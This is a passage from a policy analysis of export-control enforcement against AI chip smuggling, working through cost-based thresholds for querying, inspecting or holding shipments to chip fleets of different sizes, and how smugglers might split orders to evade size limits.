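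Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, which helped Iraq conceal a nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began using a much wider range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities. Fleet counts are similarly limited because they cover only chips on an operator's record. If a shipment is stolen before it reaches any operator, no fleet's count changes, so finding the loss depends on comparing sales and customs records with operators' reports.

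## A worked set of thresholds for small, medium and large fleets

Turning the decision rule into a schedule requires a number for every input, and nobody has established those numbers for chip diversion. The round figures below are assumptions that show how the method works, and an agency could replace them with its own.

Three of them apply throughout.

- A missed diversion does $20,000 of harm per H100-equivalent (H).
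- Every escalation step averts a quarter of that harm (r = 0.25).
- The whole fleet is at stake. For a shipment hold, this means that an order as large as the fleet is waiting to ship.

Each step therefore averts $5,000 of harm per H100-equivalent if the diversion is real. That comes to $320,000 for the small fleet (64 H100-equivalents), $10 million for the medium one (2,000) and $250 million for the large one (50,000). Each step has a different cost.

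| Escalation step | Cost of carrying it out (K), stipulated | Cost of a wrong flag (F), stipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Operator query | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| On-site inspection | $40,000 | $20,000 + $20 per H100-equivalent |
| Shipment hold | $100,000 | $500,000 + $1,000 per H100-equivalent |

The break-even probability p* is (F + K) / (F + r·H). For an inspection of the medium fleet, F is $20,000 + $20 × 2,000, or $60,000, so

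p* = ($60,000 + $40,000) / ($60,000 + $10,000,000) ≈ 1.0%

The other eight work the same way.

| Escalation step | Small fleet | Medium fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator query | $3,000 / $321,000 = **0.93%** | $3,000 / $10.0m = **0.03%** | $3,000 / $250m = **0.001%** |
| On-site inspection | $61,280 / $341,280 = **18%** | $100,000 / $10.06m = **1.0%** | $1.06m / $251m = **0.4%** |
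| Shipment hold | $664,000 / $884,000 = **75%** | $2.6m / $12.5m = **21%** | $50.6m / $300.5m = **17%** |

Fixed costs explain most of the fall from left to right. They make up 98% of the cost of inspecting the small fleet but only 6% for the large one. The hold's p* cannot drop below about 17%, however large the fleet.

The query row is the least believable because it assumes that a letter to a smuggler averts a quarter of the harm, which is unlikely. If a letter averted only 1%, p* would be 22% for the small fleet, 0.7% for the medium one and 0.03% for the large one. Queries to the medium and large fleets would still be worth sending on very little evidence.

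### How the stipulated costs compare with published ones

BIS doesn't publish the cost of an inspection, but its budget allows a rough estimate. According to *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony by the head of BIS (Kessler, 2026), the enforcement unit has $122 million and 299 positions, or about $408,000 per position. The increase he requested comes to $484,000 per new position. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2023 BIS Congressional Budget Submission* (2022) requested $1.87 million for four positions for work with Canada, including monitoring of exports there, or $467,000 each.

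The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports more than 1,440 end-use checks in a year when the agency had 12 officers overseas. That is about 120 checks per officer, though other staff did some of them. At $408,000 to $484,000 per position, a check costs roughly $3,400 to $4,000. This is close to the $3,000 per visit that Aarne and Grunewald's proposal for private auditors implies, and about a tenth of the stipulated $40,000.

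But those checks cover every kind of controlled good, and an officer who does 120 a year has less than two working days for each. Inspecting a data center properly takes longer. If an officer costs $467,000 a year, $40,000 pays for about 19 working days, enough for three people to spend six days traveling, matching serial numbers and testing machines. That seems reasonable for 2,000 chips but excessive for 64, which fit in eight servers.

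If an inspection cost $4,000, p* would be 7.4% for the small fleet, 0.6% for the medium one and 0.4% for the large one. The cost of inspectors therefore matters a lot for small fleets and hardly at all for large ones.

Mailing chips in could be cheaper still. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimated a marginal cost of $200 per chip, plus about $10.8 million a year in fixed costs. The total comes to almost $22,000 per inspection at 500 inspections a year, and under $2,400 at 5,000. Once the program exists, only the $200 belongs in K, because the fixed costs don't depend on whether an official follows up one more alert. But CSET's team considers mail-in checks insecure, so a chip that arrives on time should count for less than a successful visit.

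The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) uses a lower staff cost of $240,000 a year, but that covers only compensation. CBO expects BIS to need ten more employees under the bill to finalize rules, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That list doesn't include following up alerts, so the money for the inspectors would presumably have to come from elsewhere in BIS's budget.

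There is less evidence on holds. BIS's 2026 submission reports more than 700 detentions in a year, of goods worth over $313 million in total, but doesn't say what the detentions cost to carry out. The average detention was worth about $447,000. At the price in Megaspeed's H100 order, 2,000 chips are worth about $61 million, so a hold on a medium fleet would involve goods worth far more than BIS usually detains.

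The assumed wrong-flag cost for a hold, $1,000 per chip, may also be too low. At the reserved rental price of $3.26 an hour used earlier, it covers only about 13 days of lost rent. A 30-day hold would raise p* to 77%, 35% and 32% for the three fleets.

### What officials say diverted chips are worth

No agency appears to have published a figure for the security harm of a diverted chip. Officials usually give the sale value instead. When prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro in March 2026, the Department of Justice quoted a US attorney as saying that such schemes generate "billions of dollars in ill-gotten gains".

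CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a second case, in which a company that CRN identifies as Super Micro feared that an order for 232 servers worth $61,788,560 would end up in China. That is about $266,000 a server, or $33,000 a chip if each server held eight. The stipulated harm of $20,000 is about 60% of the price per chip.

A chip's price reflects what a buyer will pay, which may be far from the harm to anyone else, but comparing H with the price helps show what a chosen value of H implies. An official who set H at $200,000 would be claiming that a smuggled chip does damage worth six times its price, and one who set it at $2,000 would be claiming about a sixteenth.

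Penalties are a worse guide. Kessler reports that BIS's monetary penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The harm from illegal exports can't have grown twentyfold in a year, so the increase must mainly reflect which cases BIS closed and how large a penalty it imposed in each.

### Inspecting first raises the bar for a hold

Every figure in the schedule compares one step with doing nothing, so an official who could send an inspector instead shouldn't hold shipments merely because a hold is better than doing nothing.

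Suppose an inspection catches 90% of diversions and wrongly fails 9% of honest operators. Suppose also that a medium fleet has a 30% probability of diversion, well above its 21% threshold for a hold. Holding shipments immediately has a net gain of $1.15 million. Inspecting first, and holding shipments only if the operator fails, has a net gain of about $2.4 million, because it spares most honest operators the hold.

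The next table gives the thresholds when both options are available. It assumes that an inspection averts no harm unless a hold follows.

| Action | Small fleet | Medium fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, then hold if the operator fails | 43% to 90% | 3.6% to 69% | 2.4% to 64% |
| Hold without inspecting | Above 90% | Above 69% | Above 64% |

The option to inspect raises the hold threshold for the medium fleet from 21% to 69%. The 69% threshold applies only if inspectors can report before the next delivery leaves. If they can't, the only options are to hold the chips or release them, and the threshold is 21%.

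The thresholds for inspecting are also higher than in the schedule, where an inspection averts a quarter of the harm by itself. The right thresholds probably lie between the two versions, because a smuggler who has recently been inspected may well stop for a while, but may also become more careful. For the small fleet, the stricter version is more convincing. An alert at 18% followed by a failed inspection would put the probability of diversion at 69%, below the 75% needed for a hold, so inspecting at 18% makes sense only if the visit itself averts some harm.

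### A diplomatic cost reverses the order

The schedule so far treats the large fleet as private. Suppose instead that a foreign government backs the operator, and that a mistaken hold would do $100 million of diplomatic damage. This figure is another stipulation, with even less behind it than the rest. The threshold for a hold on the large fleet becomes

p* = ($150.5m + $0.1m) / ($150.5m + $250m) ≈ 38%

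That is well above the medium fleet's 21%, so the official now needs stronger evidence to act against the larger operator. Expected damage of about $15 million is enough to reverse the order, for example a 15% chance of causing $100 million of damage.

Doubling the large fleet's harm for frontier relevance brings the threshold down to 23%, still slightly above the medium fleet's.

The threshold for inspecting the state-backed fleet stays at 0.4% if the visit remains private. If there is a 10% chance that news of the visit leaks and causes the full $100 million of damage, the threshold rises to about 4%. Keeping the visit private is therefore far more important here than saving money on inspectors.

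So officials should check large fleets on weak evidence but demand strong evidence before a costly or public step. The most extreme such step is a public listing. If it idles an honest operator's chips for eight months, the lost rent is about $18,800 per H100-equivalent, compared with $5,000 of averted harm, so p* is about 79% for all three fleets, ignoring K. This assumes a listing averts a quarter of the harm. It could avert more because it binds every US supplier, but even if it averted half, the threshold would be 65%.

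### Following one alert

In the earlier example, an alert that is 20 times as likely with diversion as without it raises the probability of diversion from a base rate of 0.5% to about 9%. If inspectors then visit and the operator fails the inspection, a result 10 times as likely with diversion, the odds rise from 20:199 to 200:199, or a probability of about 50%.

| Stage | Probability | Small fleet | Medium fleet | Large fleet |
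|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 0.5% | Do nothing | Routine query | Routine query, and perhaps a routine inspection |
| After the alert | 9% | Query | Inspect | Inspect |
| After a failed inspection | 50% | No hold; keep asking questions | Hold shipments | Hold shipments, even if state-backed |

Some of the thresholds are so low that a medium or large fleet is worth a query before anything has gone wrong. The first row follows from this, since such queries amount to regular reporting. The large fleet's 0.5% is also just above its 0.4% inspection threshold, but the margin is too small to justify a program of visits, and it disappears if inspections avert harm only through holds.

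At a 9% probability of diversion, the small fleet justifies a query but not a $40,000 inspection. An evasive answer could justify the inspection by raising the probability to 18%, if operators who had diverted chips were a little more than twice as likely to give one as operators who had not. If the inspection cost $4,000, the schedule would justify it even without an answer. The small fleet would normally reach the last row only if someone else, such as the host country's customs service, inspected it.

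None of these fleets should face a public listing at 50%. The hold gives the operator a reason to cooperate while investigators look for stronger evidence.

No direct evidence supports the 0.5% base rate. The nearest data come from the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers controls on Russia and Belarus. Of 676 checks over two fiscal years, BIS rated 38 (5.6%) unfavorable and 94 unverified. The unfavorable share was 1% in the first year and 7% in the second.

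Using 5.6% as the base rate for chip fleets would be a mistake. BIS staff selected these transactions because they looked risky, so the figure already includes part of the suspicion that an alert would add. An unfavorable rating also covers violations other than diversion. The figure is more useful as a comparison with the 9%. By that measure, inspecting fleets after an alert like this one would find more wrongdoing per visit than BIS's Russia checks did.

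The audit gives more reason to doubt the other assumption, that a failed inspection is 10 times more likely if chips were diverted. In 111 of the 157 checks that auditors reviewed, staff had left shipping records or evidence from the visit out of the tracking system. For seven checks, they couldn't find any supporting documents. A supervisor who sees only a rating can't tell whether inspectors found dummy servers or a door locked for a public holiday. If a vague result is only three times more likely under diversion, it raises the probability of diversion from 9% to 23%. That barely justifies a hold on the medium fleet and isn't enough for a large state-backed one.

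With the accuracy assumed above, passing an inspection lowers the probability of diversion from 9% to about 1%. But if dummy servers fooled inspectors so often that inspections caught only 45% of diversions, the probability after a pass would still be nearly 6%, high enough to keep checking a medium or large fleet. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its secret key, which a dummy can't do.

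### One inspector, two alerts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often can't inspect every fleet above its threshold. BIS reports that its field investigators handled an average of 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Kessler testified in July 2026 that enforcement staff still had more cases and leads than they could handle.

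Suppose that a single inspection slot is open and the medium fleet's alert stands at 9.1%. The net gain from inspecting it is

0.091 × $10 million − 0.909 × $60,000 − $40,000 ≈ $815,000

Inspecting the large fleet offers the same gain at a diversion probability of only about 0.75%. An alert that is 1.5 times as likely with diversion as without it would raise the probability from the base rate to that level. Inspecting the small fleet can't match that gain, because it gains at most $280,000 even if diversion is certain.

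The tie between the medium and large fleets is sensitive to the assumptions. If the true base rate were half as high, inspecting the medium fleet would still gain about $380,000, while inspecting the large one would lose more than $100,000. Under the stricter assumption that inspections avert harm only through holds, the large fleet would need 2.7% to match the medium one. An official choosing between them should probably inspect the medium fleet and send the large one a query, which costs $3,000 at most and may resolve the alert.

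### If the harm is ten times smaller or larger

The $20,000 input is the most likely to be badly wrong. The next table shows the effect of raising or lowering it tenfold while holding all other inputs fixed, including the $100 million diplomatic cost.

| Step and fleet | H = $2,000 | H = $20,000 | H = $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection, small | Never | 18% | 1.9% |
| Inspection, medium | 9.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
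| Inspection, large | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Hold, small | Never | 75% | 18% |
| Hold, medium | 74% | 21% | 2.5% |
| Hold, large and private | 67% | 17% | 2.0% |
| Hold, large and state-backed | 86% | 38% | 5.7% |

At $2,000 of harm per H100-equivalent, the small fleet is never worth inspecting for its size alone. A $40,000 inspection that averts a quarter of the harm pays for itself only if at least $160,000 of harm is at stake, which takes 80 H100-equivalents. At $20,000 of harm per H100-equivalent, the minimum is 8.

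The table also covers errors in r and the compute at stake, because the formula uses only the product of those two inputs and harm. The $2,000 column also applies if a step averts 2.5% of the harm instead of 25%, or if an operator has diverted a tenth of its fleet instead of all of it. Either could easily be true. Tavenner quotes Feldgoise as saying that location checks could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is "unknowable".

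The thresholds keep the same order at every value of H. A hold requires more evidence than an inspection, and a small fleet requires more than a medium one. A hold also requires more evidence for a state-backed large fleet than for a medium one. The large private fleet has the lowest thresholds, though its threshold for a hold is only modestly below the medium fleet's.

The best action at a given probability often changes with H. If H is $2,000, the 9% alert doesn't quite justify inspecting the medium fleet, and a failed inspection no longer justifies a hold on any fleet. If H is $200,000, the same alert justifies inspecting even the small fleet. A hold on the medium or large fleet would also be better than doing nothing, although inspecting first would be better still. An agency that can't narrow H to within a factor of ten can therefore use the schedule to rank cases and choose which to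 check, but not to decide when to stop an operator's deliveries.

### What a dangerous user changes

These thresholds treat the small fleet as 64 ordinary chips. The next table shows the small fleet's thresholds with the earlier allowance for a dangerous user added. The allowance is the chance that the user is dangerous multiplied by the harm of an ordinary diversion of 2,000 H100-equivalents, which is $40 million here.

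| Chance that diverted chips reach a dangerous user | Inspection | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 75% |
| 1% | 14% | 67% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 35% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 11% |

With a 10% chance of a dangerous user, the alert at 9% now justifies inspecting the small fleet, and a failed inspection justifies a hold. Small fleets can now be worth inspecting even at $2,000 per chip, as long as the official keeps the $40 million fixed. That seems right, since a weapons laboratory doesn't become less dangerous when chips matter less for training frontier models. At $2,000 per chip and a 50% chance of a dangerous user, the inspection threshold is 1.2%, almost the same as before.

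Estimating that chance is the hard part. Four people charged in November 2025 allegedly sent Nvidia chips to China through a Florida company, Janford Realtor, in transactions that OODA Loop puts at about $3.89 million. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to an indictment, China's military sought the chips for designing and testing weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The Department of Justice describes the indictment as saying, more broadly, that China seeks to use AI for such work and seeks advanced chips for that purpose. That statement about China's aims would apply to any chip smuggled there, so it can't justify a 50% estimate for one buyer. Evidence about the buyer itself, such as a military unit's procurement record, could justify that estimate.

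A dangerous user may also be harder to stop. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptionally large amounts of compute, so the people behind them may find enough at home or through another smuggler. If escalation averted only 5% of the harm from a dangerous user instead of 25%, a 50% chance would give an inspection threshold of 4.6% and a hold threshold of 35% instead of 11%. An alert at 9% would still be high enough to inspect.

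## Keeping a size threshold working when smugglers adapt and chips improve

Under the illustrative schedule, an official would inspect a medium fleet once the probability of diversion reached 1%, but a small one only at 18%. A smuggler who knows this has good reason to make the operation look small, for example by splitting a purchase among shell companies or by buying openly and removing a few chips at a time.

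CNAS considers two smuggling routes most likely. In one, shell companies buy fairly small volumes of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chipmakers, and smuggle some of the chips onward. Closer scrutiny of large fleets makes the cloud company route riskier, so it may simply push smugglers toward using shell companies.

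### What a smuggler gains by splitting an order

Suppose a smuggler wants 50,000 H100s and can buy them through one company, 25 companies that take 2,000 each, or 782 that take 64 each. The inspection chances in the table and the $100,000 cost per company are invented. Burga notes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that a smuggler can set up a shell company online for as little as a few thousand dollars, so most of the $100,000 would go to premises, freight and brokers.

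| Buyers | Chance of inspecting each buyer | Chips that inspectors reach, on average | Cost of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50,000 | 90% | 45,000 | $0.1 million |
| 25 of 2,000 | 50% | 25,000 | $2.5 million |
| 782 of 64 | 2% | 1,000 | $78 million |

One broker in Epoch AI's case list reportedly bought 4,800 chips for $180 million and resold them for $230 million, a margin of about $10,400 a chip. At that margin, if an inspection stops all of a buyer's chips, splitting the order among 25 companies protects about $208 million of profit for an extra $2.4 million. Going from 25 companies to 782 protects another $250 million for about $76 million. Both steps are profitable, but the first protects far more profit per dollar spent.

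Making the 782 small purchases also means more people know about the smuggler's scheme, and a lab that wants a matched cluster with its network switches would have trouble assembling one from hundreds of resellers' stock.

Splitting also makes it almost certain that inspectors will visit at least one of the companies. With 782 buyers, even a 0.3% chance of inspecting each one gives a 90% chance of inspecting at least one, the same as for the single large buyer. How much splitting helps the smuggler depends mostly on how well officials connect cases. If they can trace one shell company to the others, splitting doesn't help at all. If they treat every case separately, the smuggler loses 64 chips at a time and carries on.

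### Spanish firms below a €6 million line

Tax enforcement provides the best evidence on how companies respond to a size threshold. In 1995, Spain's tax agency set up a unit to monitor firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms above and below that threshold face the same tax rates and paperwork, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified on average.

In *Under the Radar* (working paper 2015, journal article 2018), Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez tested whether firms avoid the unit, using data on 285,570 firms that reported revenue of between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of firms at each revenue level, leaving out the levels around €6 million, and compared it with the actual numbers. There were more firms just below the €6 million line than the fitted curve implied, and fewer just above it.

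Firms in the affected range cut their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6%. That average includes firms that didn't respond, perhaps because adjusting their accounts was too costly. Firms that did respond cut theirs by €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

Firms probably earned some of the missing revenue but hid it. If they had only produced less to stay under the threshold, spending on both materials and wages should have risen as a share of revenue when firms crossed it. The wage share did rise, but the materials share fell sharply.

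The response was stronger among wholesalers and heavy manufacturers than among shops and restaurants. Sales between businesses leave a longer paper trail, so extra auditors have more to find. By the same reasoning, chip buyers might respond strongly to a size threshold, since chips have serial numbers and can be pinged.

The Spanish figures measure fairly small adjustments near a threshold, so they don't show how many smugglers would split an order of 50,000. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez offer only anecdotal evidence of splitting in Spain, where the tax agency has documented firms moving business into new legal entities. They also cite a study of Japan that found firms posing as several smaller ones to avoid registering for value-added tax.

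### Size triggers in the chip trade

At least one smuggled order was large enough to trigger a check. The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (2024) describes a Chinese appliance company that ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. A broker had the company set up a shell company in Malaysia to hide its identity. According to the same reporting, as quoted by Epoch AI, the order's size triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

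The inspection evidently didn't stop the diversion, since Epoch AI's list includes all 2,400 chips and leaves out attempts known to have failed. Smugglers have deceived inspectors in other cases too, so a visit shouldn't close a case by itself. But the trigger at least led to a visit, which might never have happened if the buyer had split the purchase into 38 orders of 64 chips or fewer.

Burga raised a similar concern about the AI Diffusion Rule's exception, now rescinded, which allowed each company up to 1,700 H100s a year but set no limit for a country as a whole. Burga expected the exception to become the weakest part of the controls, because a smuggler could use it repeatedly through new shell companies. Thirty companies would have been enough to obtain 50,000 chips in a year.

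Burga proposed cutting the cap to 200 chips in less trusted countries and keeping the higher cap for chips with security features such as location checks. A smuggler would then need 250 companies. Registering them at $5,000 each would cost $1.25 million, about 0.1% of the chips' value at the price Burga uses. The lower cap would therefore deter smugglers mainly by forcing them to arrange more deals, each of which could expose the scheme. The concern is plausible, but nobody appears to have documented a smuggler using the exception this way.

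Lawful operators also adjust to size limits. When BIS introduced its limit of 12 million TPP on computing for Chinese customers, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might count the sites together, and whether to separate the computing that serves those customers from the rest. An operator that reorganizes for this reason has done nothing wrong, but it may look like a smuggler splitting orders.

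### Adding up linked buyers and past orders

The most direct defense against splitting is to apply the threshold to groups of linked buyers, much as the BIS rule adds up linked data centers. If officials can connect the 782 small buyers through shared owners, addresses or payments, they can again count the 50,000 chips as one fleet.

Some links will be false, because honest companies share data centers, resellers and the agents that register them. A group of 1,000 unrelated buyers contains 499,500 possible pairs. If each pair has a 0.1% chance of sharing some suspicious-looking detail, about 500 pairs will match by accident, and those matches can chain together into large groups. Requiring two independent matches, each with a 0.1% chance, would cut the expected number of false pairs to about 0.5. But a careful smuggler would leave fewer links, so officials could send a query after one match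 and combine the fleets after two.

A running total can catch purchases split over time, which a limit on single shipments can miss. Under the Diffusion Rule's exception, a shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more required advance notice to BIS, and a buyer had to notify BIS on reaching its annual cap, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Since 200 H100s come to just under 3.2 million TPP, a buyer could have taken almost the whole annual allowance in nine shipments without either notice. The cap also applied to calendar years, so a buyer could have taken a full allowance in December and another in January, for a total of nearly 3,400 chips within weeks. A total over the previous 12 months would count both allowances together.

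Running totals burden honest operators that are growing. An operator that adds an eight-chip server every week buys 416 chips in a year, and any growing company eventually crosses a limit on lifetime purchases. Officials can reduce the burden by subtracting chips that a reliable recent check has accounted for.

Detecting slow removal of chips from an existing fleet requires a running total of losses. In the earlier example, a medium fleet normally loses 9 chips a year to failures, and the alert line is 18. An operator could sell 8 more a year and usually stay below the line. Over five years, the fleet should lose 45 chips to failures, and the same three-standard-deviation rule puts the line at 66. With a five-year total, the operator can hide only about 20 chips, or 4 a year.

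However, a five-year total accumulates any error in the expected failure rate. If an honest operator's chips fail at twice the assumed rate, it will lose about 90 chips in five years and far exceed the threshold. The operator can explain the excess with records of what happened to each dead chip. A five-year total is also slow to reveal a sudden theft, so officials need a monthly or annual count alongside it.

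### Why some small fleets need random checks

Linking cases works only if officials first find one of the companies. If inspectors never visit small fleets, smugglers can avoid inspection by keeping their fleets small, but always inspecting small fleets would waste most of the visits. Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game.

This hypothetical example has one agency and one small buyer with 64 chips. The agency's costs come from the illustrative schedule. A buyer who diverts the chips loses $5.4 million, including the chips and a penalty, if inspectors check, and makes $0.6 million if nobody does. A check always catches a diversion.

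| | Buyer diverts | Buyer complies |
|---|---|---|
| Agency checks | Agency's cost: $1.0 million. Buyer loses $5.4 million | Agency's cost: $61,280. Buyer gains nothing |
| Agency doesn't check | Agency's cost: $1.28 million. Buyer gains $0.6 million | Agency's cost: zero. Buyer gains nothing |

(The agency's costs include the harm of the diversion and an honest buyer's losses from a check.)

No combination of fixed choices by the agency and the buyer is stable. If the agency never checks, the buyer diverts, and then a check would save the agency $280,000. If the agency always checks, the buyer complies, and every check wastes $61,280. So both have to choose unpredictably.

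Let c be the chance of a check. The buyer gains nothing on average from diverting when

0.6 × (1 − c) = 5.4 × c

which gives c = 10%. Let q be the chance that the buyer diverts. The agency is indifferent between checking and not checking when

q × $280,000 = (1 − q) × $61,280

which gives q = 18%. That is the small fleet's break-even probability for an inspection, p*, because both calculations balance the same costs.

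The agency can greatly reduce its average cost by committing in advance to the share of small buyers it will check. When neither side commits, that cost is about $230,000 per buyer. If the agency announces that it will check slightly more than 10% of small buyers and does so, they have no reason to divert chips, and the cost falls to about $6,000.

Checking small buyers can be worthwhile even though most would never consider smuggling. Each undeterred smuggler does $1.28 million of harm, so checking 10% of small buyers is worthwhile if more than about 0.5% of them would otherwise divert their chips. An official judging each check separately would decide against it, because 0.5% is far below the 18% probability needed to justify a single check. The thresholds differ because a committed program can prevent a diversion entirely, while a check on a single case averts only a quarter of the harm.

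Such a commitment is hard to keep because, once the program works, inspectors will find nothing and a manager with a backlog will be tempted to reassign them. Reassigning them is harder if the number of inspections is fixed and someone outside the team randomly selects what to inspect.

Inspecting 10% of small fleets each year would also be expensive. If there were 5,000 small fleets, this would require 500 inspections a year, more than a quarter of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS reported for all controlled goods in fiscal 2025. At $40,000 each, the 500 inspections would cost $20 million.

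A cheaper design is to draw chips at random instead of companies, and visit the place where each selected chip should be. If officials draw one chip a year for every 5,000 on record, a fleet of 50,000 H100s gets 10 draws on average. The 782 buyers of 64 chips each also get about 10 draws between them, so splitting the order doesn't change the expected number of visits. The chance that officials visit none of the 782 in a year is about 1 in 22,000. A million chips would require 200 visits a year, less than a quarter of the number in Aarne and Grunewald's proposal for private auditors.

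This design is good at exposing large rings but does little to deter a lone buyer of 64 chips, who has only a 1.3% chance of a visit each year. At that rate, the loss from being caught would have to be about $46 million, instead of $5.4 million, to deter the buyer. An agency mainly concerned with large rings could accept this, but one worried about weapons laboratories would also have to investigate small buyers individually.

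Tax agencies face a similar choice and tend to concentrate audits on large firms, although small firms account for 43% of the gap between tax owed and tax paid in the United Kingdom (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022). Small chip fleets may account for a much smaller share of diversion, but random checks are one of the few ways to find out.

### Should the thresholds be secret?

A smuggler can't stay just below a threshold without knowing where it is. Spanish firms had a published figure to aim for. If BIS kept its thresholds secret, a smuggler would have to guess, and a cautious one might split orders into smaller, less profitable pieces than necessary.

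A fixed secret threshold probably wouldn't stay secret, though. Smugglers could try orders of different sizes and see which ones led to a visit. Distributors handle many orders and could also notice the pattern, and some may be working with smugglers.

Secrecy also hurts honest operators. Before they can promise chips to customers or borrow money to buy them, they need to know which records to keep, how long they have to answer a query, and how long a hold can last. An operator that doesn't know why inspectors came can't easily reassure its lenders. Secret rules make it harder to notice if officials treat similar companies differently, unless someone such as the Commerce Department's inspector general reviews the decisions.

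An agency could publish operators' duties, deadlines and rights of appeal but withhold the details of how it scores alerts and links buyers. It could also publish the rate at which it selects chips at random, because knowing that officials select one chip in 5,000 doesn't help a smuggler find a safe size.

Publishing the draw should also reduce the harm done by a wrong flag. If every operator knows that some visits are random, a visit is weaker evidence that the operator is under suspicion, so lenders and customers should be less likely to panic.

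### What happens to a limit when chips improve

A fixed limit in TPP covers fewer chips as chips get faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data center chips has doubled every 1.44 years. At that pace, the number of new chips that fit under the limit halves about every 17 months.

The next table applies this to BIS's limit of 12 million TPP. The Rubin figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, which gives a 4-bit speed of 35,000 trillion operations a second for training and 50,000 trillion for running models. Multiplying these speeds by four bits gives the TPP range.

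| Chip | TPP | Chips that add up to 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 to 40,000 | 300 to 330 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 140,000 to 200,000 | 60 to 86 |

The higher B200 count is from TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*. Nvidia's Rubin rack holds 72 chips and comes to either 10.1 million or 14.4 million TPP, so whether one rack exceeds the limit depends on which speed BIS uses.

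TPP also rises faster than the computing power most developers can use for training. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, explains that 4-bit arithmetic makes Blackwell chips look stronger than they are for current work, because most training probably didn't use it yet. By 8-bit speed, the 200 B300s that reach the limit equal only 500 H100s, a third fewer than the number of H100s needed to reach it. The gap will matter less if developers adopt 4-bit training, as the institute expected some to do in 2026.

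Spain never revised its €6 million threshold in the years the study covers. The number of firms in the special unit rose from 11,107 in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007, mainly because of ordinary economic growth. The unit's staff stagnated, so each firm presumably got about a third as much attention. A fixed threshold for chip fleets would have the same problem much sooner, because computing power grows far faster than company revenue.

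### Three ways to set a limit over time

An agency could keep the limit fixed, raise it with the compute used to train frontier models, or set it as a share of China's stock of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. No one appears to publish a growth rate for China's stock alone. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, based on chip sales. The table uses this rate for China's stock, on the assumption that it grows at the same pace.

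| Year | Fixed limit | Share of China's stock | Indexed to frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 758 | 758 | 758 |
| 2027 | 758 | 1,970 | 3,790 |
| 2028 | 758 | 5,120 | 18,950 |
| 2029 | 758 | 13,300 | 94,750 |

(All limits are in H100-equivalents.)

Indexing the limit to frontier training raises it much too quickly. By 2029 a smuggler could divert a fleet that counts as large today, or almost two of them, and stay below the limit. The index would make sense if completing a frontier training run were the only harm, but labs use most of their compute for other things.

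A threshold set as a share of China's compute stock better fits the mostly proportional pattern of harm. If the harm from a diversion depends on how much it adds to what Chinese developers already have, the same number of chips does less harm each year. Inspections don't get cheaper at the same rate, so the smallest fleet worth inspecting grows. In the worked schedule, that minimum is 8 H100-equivalents, and it would rise to about 21 if the harm per H100-equivalent fell by a factor of 2.6.

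The stock used to set the limit should exclude smuggled chips, because otherwise successful smuggling would loosen the limit. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling supplied about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, so including those chips would raise the limit by half. The exclusion is hard to calculate because the estimate of smuggled compute is so uncertain.

China's stock may also grow at a different rate from the world's. The Institute for Progress cites a forecast that production of Huawei's AI chip dies would rise about 2.75 times between the first and last quarters of 2026, but production could grow much faster or slower than the total stock. An agency could use a cautious estimate and correct it each year, since a limit set too high for one year gives smugglers more room than one set slightly too low.

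The separate allowance for dangerous users should remain a fixed amount rather than being indexed, because the damage a weapons laboratory can do with a few chips doesn't depend on how many chips other Chinese companies own.

Faster chips may also make it harder to split a large purchase into small orders. Measured by TPP, a Rubin rack equals roughly 640 to 910 H100s, so the equivalent of 50,000 H100s would fit in 55 to 79 racks. If suppliers sold only whole racks, a smuggler couldn't divide that amount among 782 buyers. But if they also sell eight-chip servers, as they do for earlier generations, small orders will remain possible, and each will contain far more computing power than a small order does now.

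An annual review could update the limit along with the harm per chip, rental prices and inspection costs. More frequent changes would make it hard for operators to plan, and announcing a tighter limit in advance could lead buyers to rush their orders. BIS could reconsider its own limit now, since it is accepting comments on the remote-access rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster identifies the limit and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise.

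### Signs that a threshold is in the wrong place

An agency needs evidence from its own cases to know whether a threshold still works. Several patterns are worth tracking, though each can have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Likely problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
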